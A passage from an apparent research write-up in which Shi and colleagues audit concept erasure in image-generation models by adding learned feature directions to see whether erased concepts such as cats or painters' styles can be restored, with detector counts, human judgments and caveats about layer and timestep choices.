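| Features of another concept | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Random features, same size | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The random features rule out the size of the disturbance as an explanation. The autoencoder helps overall, but the simple mean difference works better for styles. When the layers were chosen the other way, the audit's average fell from 40 to 21 percent, so the result depends considerably on where the researchers intervene.

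Since the added direction comes from the original model, it might supply the concept instead of revealing what the erased model retains. When Shi and colleagues added the direction for cats to prompts about dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for a random direction, so the direction can produce cats that the prompt didn't request. But the direction is the same list of numbers at every position of the image, so it contains no layout, and the erased model must have supplied the shape of any complete cat that appears. A mere patch of fur is much weaker evidence that the erased model retains the concept.

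These figures are exploratory, because Shi and colleagues made some choices after seeing test results. They therefore ran a new test, with every choice fixed in advance, on a model from which UCE had erased the concept of cats. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features and 21 for the original model. In a separate sample, three people judged 12 of 20 images to show a recognisable cat, compared with 2 of 20 for random features. A pilot on FLUX.1[schnell] with English springers was inconclusive (11 of 48 images against 8).

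The audit also shows how much the choice of window and noisy image matters. In an earlier set of 72 audits, adding the features at every step restored the concept in 24 percent of images on average. Adding them only in the first half of the steps restored it in 19 percent, and adding them only in the second half restored it in 9 percent. But for one erasure of Seurat's style, adding them only in the second half restored the style in 88 percent of images, compared with 6 percent for the first half.

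For the cats, Shi and colleagues compared the original and erased models both on each model's own run and on identical noisy images. Each comparison yielded 30 features, but only 8 appeared in both sets. In separate runs, a feature may look weakened by the erasure partly because the erased model is already generating a different image. The definition of the immediate effect therefore uses the same xᵢ for both predictions.

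Failing to restore a concept does not prove that it is gone. For example, no set of sparse features restored the style of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner under more than one erasure method, but adding the mean difference restored their brushwork.
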